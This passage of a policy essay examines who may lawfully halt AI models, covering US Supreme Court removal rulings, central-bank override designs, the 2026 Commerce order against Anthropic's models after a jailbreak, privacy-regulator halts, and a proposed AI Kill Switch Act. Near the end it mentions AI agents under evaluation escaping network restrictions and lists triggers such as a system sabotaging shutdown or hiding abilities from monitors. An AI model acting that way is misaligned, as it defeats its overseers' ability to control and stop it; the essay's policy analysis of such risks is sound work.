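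Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that no clause of the Constitution gives the president an unlimited power of removal. Congress had protected commissioners since 1887, and presidents across the political spectrum had signed the laws. She quoted the Court's 1935 observation that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon" to resist that person's will. She also predicted that "chaos will follow" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

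Roberts did not really dispute Sotomayor's point about dependence. He quoted James Madison's view that officials ought to depend on the president, and the president on the community. The two sides largely agree that an official the president can fire will be more obedient, but they disagree about whether the Constitution requires that obedience.

The decision directly covers only the FTC, but by Roberts's reasoning, executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. It would almost certainly also include ordering a halt to an AI model. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the dissenters listed the NRC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies whose heads the president could now remove without cause.

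The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is no longer independent and that accidents are now more likely unless others do more to prevent them. It points out that the law still requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public, and that judges now decide for themselves what that law means. Insurers may also charge more to reactor owners who neglect safety. The essay bases its forecast on the NRC's new legal position and workload. It cites no shutdown that the NRC has abandoned since the ruling, so the forecast remains untested.

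### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court kept Lisa Cook in her job as a Federal Reserve governor by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 a housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Trump called for her resignation on social media and then tried to dismiss her. Cook denied the accusation and sued.

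Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. They held that courts may review a president's reasons for removing a Fed governor. The president must also tell the governor what the evidence is and allow time for a reply. A post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard. Roberts did not fully define "cause" but wrote that it must be substantial. A court should ask whether the governor is truly unfit or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. The ruling is interim, so Trump may try again with the proper procedure.

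Roberts justified the different treatment of the Fed by its history. In 1791 the First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. A second bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton wanted a bank that could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is close to the modern idea of time inconsistency. Hamilton's reasoning would also apply to AI halts, but the founders set up no independent body with the power to stop dangerous machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it decides on other officials.

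Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. The other dissenters, Justices Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, mainly objected that the Court was settling too much at an early stage of the case. Barrett also saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Sotomayor had made a similar complaint in *Slaughter*, asking why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

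Congress probably cannot avoid the ruling by making the Fed the AI regulator. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm commentary, treats this as a prohibition, although Roberts's wording is more cautious.

### What Congress can still do for an AI regulator

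Congress could still try to protect a body that only investigates and reports. In *Slaughter*, Roberts distinguished the power to enforce the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore be able to stop the president from dismissing the head of an institute that tested AI models and published the results. Such an institute would resemble the unelected monitors Maskin and Tirole suggest, who advise elected officials. But its claim to protection would weaken as its findings gained more effect. If the law banned every model that failed its tests, a court might decide that the institute was using executive power.

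Voting rules are another option. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require support from both parties. It would also slow decisions and sometimes prevent them.

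A four-vote rule for every decision would make justified halts rarer, as Sah and Stiglitz's formula implies. Congress could instead let three members order a halt but require four to lift it. If the president then dismissed two members who wanted to keep the halt, the remaining three could not lift it until the Senate confirmed a new member. But a president could also dismiss members before they ordered a halt and replace them with people who would never order one.

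Congress could also require the regulator to halt any model that crossed a defined threshold, and let outsiders sue if the regulator did nothing. That legal duty would remain even if the president fired the official responsible for carrying it out. The failure of AmTrust suggests that such duties are weaker in practice than on paper, though a right to sue would strengthen them. Those who prefer private auditors see *Slaughter* as a reason to leave less of the work to government.

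Congress should probably not write for-cause protection into an AI law. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to challenge agencies' past decisions by arguing that the agencies' structure was unlawful. The Court did not decide whether such challenges can succeed. Until it does, a developer facing a halt could cite the invalid protection to challenge the order.

Agencies that already have broad powers are likely to keep them even when the president controls the agencies. Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would direct them. He thought a president would probably veto any attempt to take that power back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, and limiting the regulator's powers would be much easier before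 a president controls them.

### Overriding a central bank in public

Some countries protect their central bankers but let ministers overrule them openly. Canada chose this arrangement after a 1961 dispute between the government and James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada. The government introduced a bill to declare his job vacant, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the post on the understanding that a government that disagreed with the bank would have to give it a formal directive. Parliament put this into law in 1967.

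New Zealand and the United Kingdom later adopted their own versions.

| Law | When the government may direct the bank | How long the direction lasts | What makes it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1967 | When the minister and the bank disagree on monetary policy and have consulted | A period that the directive must state | Official publication, and a copy to Parliament |
| New Zealand, 1989 | When it wants a goal other than stable prices | Up to 12 months, with extensions | Official publication, and a copy to Parliament |
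| United Kingdom, 1998 | In "extreme economic circumstances", if the public interest requires it | 28 days, or three months if both houses approve | A copy to Parliament, and a vote to continue |

No government has used these powers to direct monetary policy. That could mean the clauses work well, or that ministers get what they want without using them.

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* explains how a power of override can matter even if nobody uses it. Lohmann starts with Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker but lets the government overrule the banker at a price, c, such as public embarrassment. In a simplified version, if the banker's policy is a distance d from what the government wants, the government suffers a loss of kd², where k measures how much it minds. It will overrule the banker only if

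kd² > c.

The banker knows this and stays within √(c/k) of the government's preferred policy. In ordinary times the banker's own choice falls within that distance, so the banker can follow it. After a severe shock, such as a sudden rise in oil prices, that choice may fall outside it, and the banker then gives way just enough to avoid an override.

Lohmann concluded that the government should be able to overrule the central banker, but not easily. If it could do so with no difficulty, it would in effect make every decision. If it could never do so, a strict banker could do serious damage in a crisis by refusing to change policy.

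A regulator who must either halt an AI system or leave it alone has less room to compromise than a central banker. A regulator who expects to be overruled can order the halt and be overruled publicly, or hold back without the public knowing. One who could also take smaller measures, such as capping the number of users, could give way a little and still reduce the danger.

### Whether an open override would make halts rarer

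Any power to overrule a regulator will prevent some halts that would stand if nobody could overrule it. But even Canada's nuclear commission, whose members could be removed only for cause, could not stop Parliament from overruling it by law. It is more useful to compare such a power with a system in which a leader can overrule a regulator quietly, by telephone or by dismissal.

In the earlier example, a justified halt would lose the leader 10 in support and spare the public only 7.5 of harm before the election, so the leader gains 2.5 by overriding it. If a public override carries a penalty of 5 for the leader, the halt stands. But if a regulator wrongly halted a system that hospitals depend on, and the leader would gain 30 by reversing the order, the same penalty would not prevent the leader from correcting the mistake.

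The risk of political backlash deters a leader who only mildly wants to overrule a halt, but it does not always protect the halts that matter, because a popular system can also be very dangerous. At Chalk River, overruling the regulator carried almost no political risk. Legislators in every party let the bill through because the patients who needed isotopes were easy to identify and the people whom an accident might have harmed were not. Similarly, the users of a popular AI model would be easier to identify than the people it might harm, so a halt on it would be easier to overrule.

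Central banks have a protection that an AI regulator would lack. If a government publicly ordered a central bank to cut interest rates, investors might expect more inflation and charge the government more to borrow. Investors would have little reason to punish a government for overruling a regulator that had stopped an AI model, and the developer's shares would probably rise. The law would therefore have to provide most of the deterrent. Britain's rule that an override lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it seems the best model, because it makes many politicians share the blame.

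A direction on interest rates affects the whole economy, while overriding an AI regulator would usually favour one company. Ministers would be tempted to help a donor or a national champion. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the minister to publish the reasons for the decision and any contact with the company that preceded it.

Published reasons are useful only if people can judge them, but some evidence about dangerous models must stay secret. The regulator could publish as much of its finding as possible and show the rest to a committee of legislators with security clearance. Otherwise a minister could call the evidence weak, and nobody outside the government could check whether that was true.

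With a time limit, the leader has to defend the override again if the danger remains, and the developer has a deadline for fixing the problem. But even a short override can do permanent damage if the developer publishes the model's files before it expires. The law could ban publication until the regulator lifted the halt or the legislature ended it permanently.

These safeguards would do little for later halts if the leader could still punish the regulator. Parliament's override at Chalk River was public, limited to 120 days and defensible on the evidence, but the cabinet still removed Keen. An official who expects the same treatment has a strong reason to avoid any halt the government might want to reverse. Canada could prevent this by protecting the post of its nuclear regulator's president in law, but after *Slaughter* Congress probably cannot give the head of an American AI regulator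 the same protection.

Requiring a president to explain a dismissal may not protect a regulator much either. Federal law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

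Congress has more freedom to regulate how a regulator's decision is overruled than how a regulator is dismissed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on agency procedure. Congress could therefore require that any order lifting a halt on an AI system come with published reasons and expire after a fixed time, and it could let courts review the order. A new commissioner chosen by the president for loyalty would still have to meet those requirements.

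Copying Britain's parliamentary vote would be harder, because in 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress would probably have to write the law so that the halt resumed automatically unless both houses passed a bill to end it and the president signed it. Lawyers would dispute whether that took too much power from the president, and the courts have not ruled on anything quite like it.

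## Halts of AI systems so far

No American regulator has the power to halt an AI model. The most important halt so far came from the executive. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

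Italy, Brazil, California and several Asian countries have also halted AI systems. Only some of the officials responsible were safe from dismissal, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to defend computer systems. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters meant to block requests that could help a hacker. Anthropic launched both on 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

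*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with about 50 organisations in addition to the 111 on a government-approved list. Officials suspected one of the 50, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

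On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Digital Today reported that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration thought the evidence was sufficient. According to Anthropic's side, officials told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who warned of civil and criminal penalties. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

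As written, the order covered only foreigners. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the order would force Anthropic to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. It also reports that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction.

The executive therefore issued an order about a day after a warning, much sooner than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 1979. But that left officials little time to find out whether Amazon's discovery was important.

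### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export something, with immediate effect. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

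The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries such as Russia and China. Lutnick did not explain which military uses he had in mind, or why the ban should also cover Canadians. The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

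It is also unclear whether someone who types a question to a model over the internet has received an export, because the user gets an answer but not the model's files. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it decided that potential access to a technology does not count as an export. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on millions of its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably not persuade a court, because the rules on sharing software with foreigners inside the country exempt compiled programs, even though people can reverse-engineer those too with effort.

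Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks its authority was at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

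No court decided the point. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated. A developer in that position has good reasons not to sue, because a case can outlast the halt and the officials it would sue are the ones who can end it. In Germany, RWE won a ruling that the shutdown of its Biblis reactors was unlawful, but the ruling came nearly two years after the shutdown. A right of appeal against short halts may therefore be of little use unless judges must hear the case within days.

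### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, a US official told Axios, and various agency heads then gradually approved a later version. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned for everyone on 1 July.

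The main technical change was a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, and CAISI's own findings would help to settle the matter.

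*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Lutnick set beyond the filter. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

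The government therefore used a halt over one jailbreak to gain influence over models that did not yet exist. Congress had not given it that influence. Ten days before the halt, Trump had signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that companies are still nominally free to release models, but in practice must meet standards that officials set in secret.

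### Whether the halt was justified

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety. An export lawyer argues more generally in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believe foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and settle the technical arguments later.

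That rule is reasonable when the harm could be permanent and the suspension is short. The timing was also good, because customers had used Fable for only three days and few could have come to depend on it.

But the public evidence suggests that this danger was small. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, removing Fable took almost nothing away from hackers. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In the letter, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, they complained that the government had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the researchers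 had only asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from a lenient verdict, and it had shown Moussouris the report. In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models could repeat what Amazon had done, but that doesn't show how much more a determined attacker could have got out of Fable with the same method. Amazon needed only about two days to get past safeguards that Anthropic called its strongest ever. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, so a flaw in its safeguards might deserve more alarm than the same flaw in another model's.

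The order looks more like a wrongful halt than a justified one, but nobody outside the government can be confident of this because officials did not publish their tests or their reasons.

The administration's motives for the order are open to question. It had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since the winter, and Sacks had earlier accused the company of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Some critics partly blamed Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought Amodei had brought this on himself by frightening people.

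Many critics did not object to the government having such a power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic itself supported letting the government block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the halt may have been legitimate and that another president might also have ordered it. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with published reasons and a right to challenge them in court. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes licensing, thinks the informal system is in some ways worse than licensing because a company has nothing definite to dispute.

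Foreign governments also lost access, including some that had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in essential systems. European politicians called the American power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to build their own models. A president who halts a model used around the world therefore makes allies less willing to depend on the next one. An independent American regulator could have done the same damage, since it would have had no duty to consult them either.

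### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released it to the public on 9 July.

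The delay was not strictly a halt, because OpenAI was free to refuse. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), however, OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and did not want this to become normal. It had just seen a rival lose its best product in an evening, so it was probably less free to refuse than the official implied.

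The GPT-5.6 case counts against the idea that spite alone explains the treatment of Anthropic. Officials held back OpenAI's model even though the company was on much better terms with the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. But officials treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch instead of issuing an ultimatum after it. They may have learned from the Anthropic case, or they may have favored a company they were on good terms with.

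The delay has some merit as an example of prevention. The government acted before anyone depended on the model, the restriction was mild, and CAISI used the time for tests. Politicians showed the kind of early caution they are supposed to be bad at, but they did so during a public scare about AI and hacking, and nobody can say whether they would do it in a quieter year. A request also leaves nothing for a court to review, as with Naoto Kan's request to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant.

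### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The earlier dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of how an executive might misuse its power over AI companies. Anthropic's contract terms banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree on 24 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

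On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use them for Pentagon work either.

The designation did not halt Claude, which remained on sale to everyone else. A customer may also choose not to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But the designation looked like punishment because it applied a security label to Anthropic for insisting on limits, and that label affected Anthropic's business with other companies.

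Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite conclusions about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation and saw no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

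Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

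Whoever wins, the dispute shows that the executive has a conflict of interest that a separate regulator would not have. The executive is one of the largest potential customers for frontier models, and in this case it was pressing a developer to loosen restrictions. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system on which American forces depend. An executive that needs a model for its armed forces may be slow to halt it. France's government had a similar conflict, because it had a financial interest in keeping EDF's reactors running.

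### Halts by data protection authorities

The independent bodies that have halted AI systems so far are privacy regulators. Italy's parliament elects the four members of the country's data protection authority for a single seven-year term. European law forbids ministers to instruct them and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job. The authority is about as well protected as any regulator in this comparison.

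On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in the country. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on so much personal data, had not told people about it and did not check users' ages. A leak of some users' conversations and payment details ten days earlier had drawn attention to the service. The authority's chairman issued the order alone under an emergency rule, and the other members confirmed it afterwards. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

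Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, publicly called the order against OpenAI disproportionate. He could do nothing more, and the order stood until the company met its terms. This is the clearest example so far of an independent regulator keeping an AI system halted against a senior minister's wishes.

On 12 April the authority published conditions with a deadline for each. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to that use and add an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same practices, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

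It is harder to say whether the halt was worthwhile. Other European authorities had the same law and let ChatGPT run while they set up a joint task force. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. The loss was small, but the benefit was only a few privacy notices and an age check that was easy to fool.

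The authority acted even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had already published the files of its main model, so Italians could go on using copies that ran elsewhere, regardless of whether the order came from an independent regulator or the elected executive.

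Brazil's data protection authority is less independent of the executive. It is attached to the justice ministry, but its directors serve fixed terms and the president cannot remove them at will. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts and set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day Meta failed to comply. When Meta asked it to reconsider, the authority refused but allowed more time, and Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil in the meantime. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban after Meta promised to provide clearer notices, make opting out simpler and exclude children's data.

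### Halts by agencies under elected leaders

California's Department of Motor Vehicles answers to the governor, who can dismiss its director at will. On 24 October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors controlled. Three weeks earlier another car had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. It never got the permits back.

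That summer the California Public Utilities Commission, an independent body, had been more lenient than the motor vehicles department, whose officials the governor could dismiss. The commission's five members serve six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials warned that the cars were obstructing fire engines. One of the three who voted in favor had been a lawyer at Cruise. A week after the vote, the motor vehicles department, worried by new collisions, got Cruise to halve its fleet.

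On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The ban dealt with the fault and kept most of the cars' safety benefit, because they could still run on city streets. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so a complete ban might well have made the roads more dangerous.

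In early January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok in response on 10 January. Malaysia's communications regulator, which takes direction from a minister, followed the next day, after two warnings to Musk's companies. The Philippines blocked it later that week. All three restored access between 21 January and 1 February, after promises of better filters.

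Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is independent of ministers. On 12 January it opened an investigation into X, the social network through which most people used Grok, but did not block anything. It had to gather evidence and hear from the company before it could ask a court for a block. By 15 January X had restricted the image tool. The Asian governments could act at once because their laws let officials block websites without a court order. They also ran little political risk, because few voters would defend such images.

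### Comparing the cases

| System and place | Who decided, and how independent | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Terms of release | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority; independent | Data leak and use of personal data | None | 4 weeks | Published list with deadlines | Fine of €15 million, challenged in court |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Data protection authority; fixed terms | New privacy policy | Days to comply | 2 months | Notices, opt-out, no children's data | Authority reconsidered its own order |
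| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Data protection authority; independent | Company denied that the law applied | 2 days after questions | No end date | None agreed | None known |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Agency under the governor | Injury and missing video | None | Never lifted | Proof of safety | Company admitted a false report |
| Grok, Asia, 2026 | Ministries and a regulator under a minister | Sexualised images | Two warnings in Malaysia | 1 to 3 weeks | Promised filters | None known |
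| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Commerce Department, for the president | Jailbreak | 90 minutes | 18 days | New filter and promises about future models | Lawsuit dropped |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | White House offices, by request | Fear of hacking | Before launch | 13 days | Government tests | Nothing to review |
| Waymo on freeways, California, 2026 | State government | Cars entered a closed road | Not known | From 11 November | Not known | None so far |

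Independence doesn't explain which officials acted fast or gave fair warning. Italy's authority gave OpenAI no more chance to defend itself beforehand than Lutnick gave Anthropic. The larger difference was in what officials published. Italy and Brazil issued reasons under existing laws, and the companies knew what they had to do. Cruise also knew what it had to do, although the agency that suspended it works for the governor. The Commerce Department had no law written for the purpose and did not disclose its reasons. This supports the view that a good statute could provide much of what people want from an independent regulator, whoever applies it.

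The cases are weaker evidence about whether officials have the courage to halt a powerful company. Italy, Brazil and the three Asian governments all halted foreign companies, which employ few local voters and pay little to local politicians. Only the American cases involved domestic companies. Elected leaders and the agencies under them ordered those halts, against firms as large as Anthropic and General Motors. But Anthropic was already out of favour with the president, and Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, had lost the trust of its home city.

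These eight cases, like the nuclear ones, leave out every system that officials considered halting but let run, so they cannot show how often politicians delay. The independent authorities were enforcing privacy law, and none was responsible for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The authorities may have been willing to act boldly partly because little was at stake.

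A much better test would be a case in which an independent regulator halted a domestic company's popular model because of test results, before anyone was hurt, while the government wanted it restored. Salvini's complaint about ChatGPT comes closest, but it concerned an American product that was four months old.

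## How laws and bills assign the power to halt AI models

European Union law specifies who may halt an AI model. The United States has only bills, none of which Congress had passed as of early December 2026, so the government can halt a model only by using a power meant for something else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export controls, a use that *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called unprecedented.

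### The European Commission and national authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products people use, such as software that sorts job applications.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, though it can skip this in an emergency. The developer can then go to the EU's courts. The Act sets no time limit on a recall.

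The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 did not change those dates, but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. National authorities can already act against banned uses, such as social scoring.

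The Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no rule on how long their heads serve or who may dismiss them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has the same gap. Europe's privacy regulators, including the Italian one that halted ChatGPT, have much stronger protection. If another country's authority objects to a national halt, or the Commission thinks the halt breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether it was justified and can make the country withdraw it.

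The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission most of the responsibility for supervising products whose maker built the underlying model, such as a leading laboratory's own chatbot, so it matters how independent the Commission is.

The European Commission is somewhere between an independent regulator and an executive. The EU treaties forbid its members to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission's president can make a single member resign, and the office that supervises AI models belongs to the department that promotes Europe's technology industry. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. The conflict of interest may be weaker in Europe, because most of the leading models are American and a recall would threaten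 few European jobs. The Commission may have more reason to fear American trade retaliation.

### Homeland Security, after an incident

In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

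The secretary could give the order only once an incident "has occurred" outside structured testing. Four kinds of event would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
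- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires anyone to get hurt, so the secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. The last is broad enough to cover much ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may obey every instruction and hide nothing, so it might not meet any of them until somebody had used it and ten people had died.

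The exclusion for testing is also hard to apply. In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got around their network restrictions. They were still being tested but had left the test's boundaries, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that was an incident under the bill.

The order must be proportionate, so it might cut off only one group of users. Under the bill, the department must also consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, switch off one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version.

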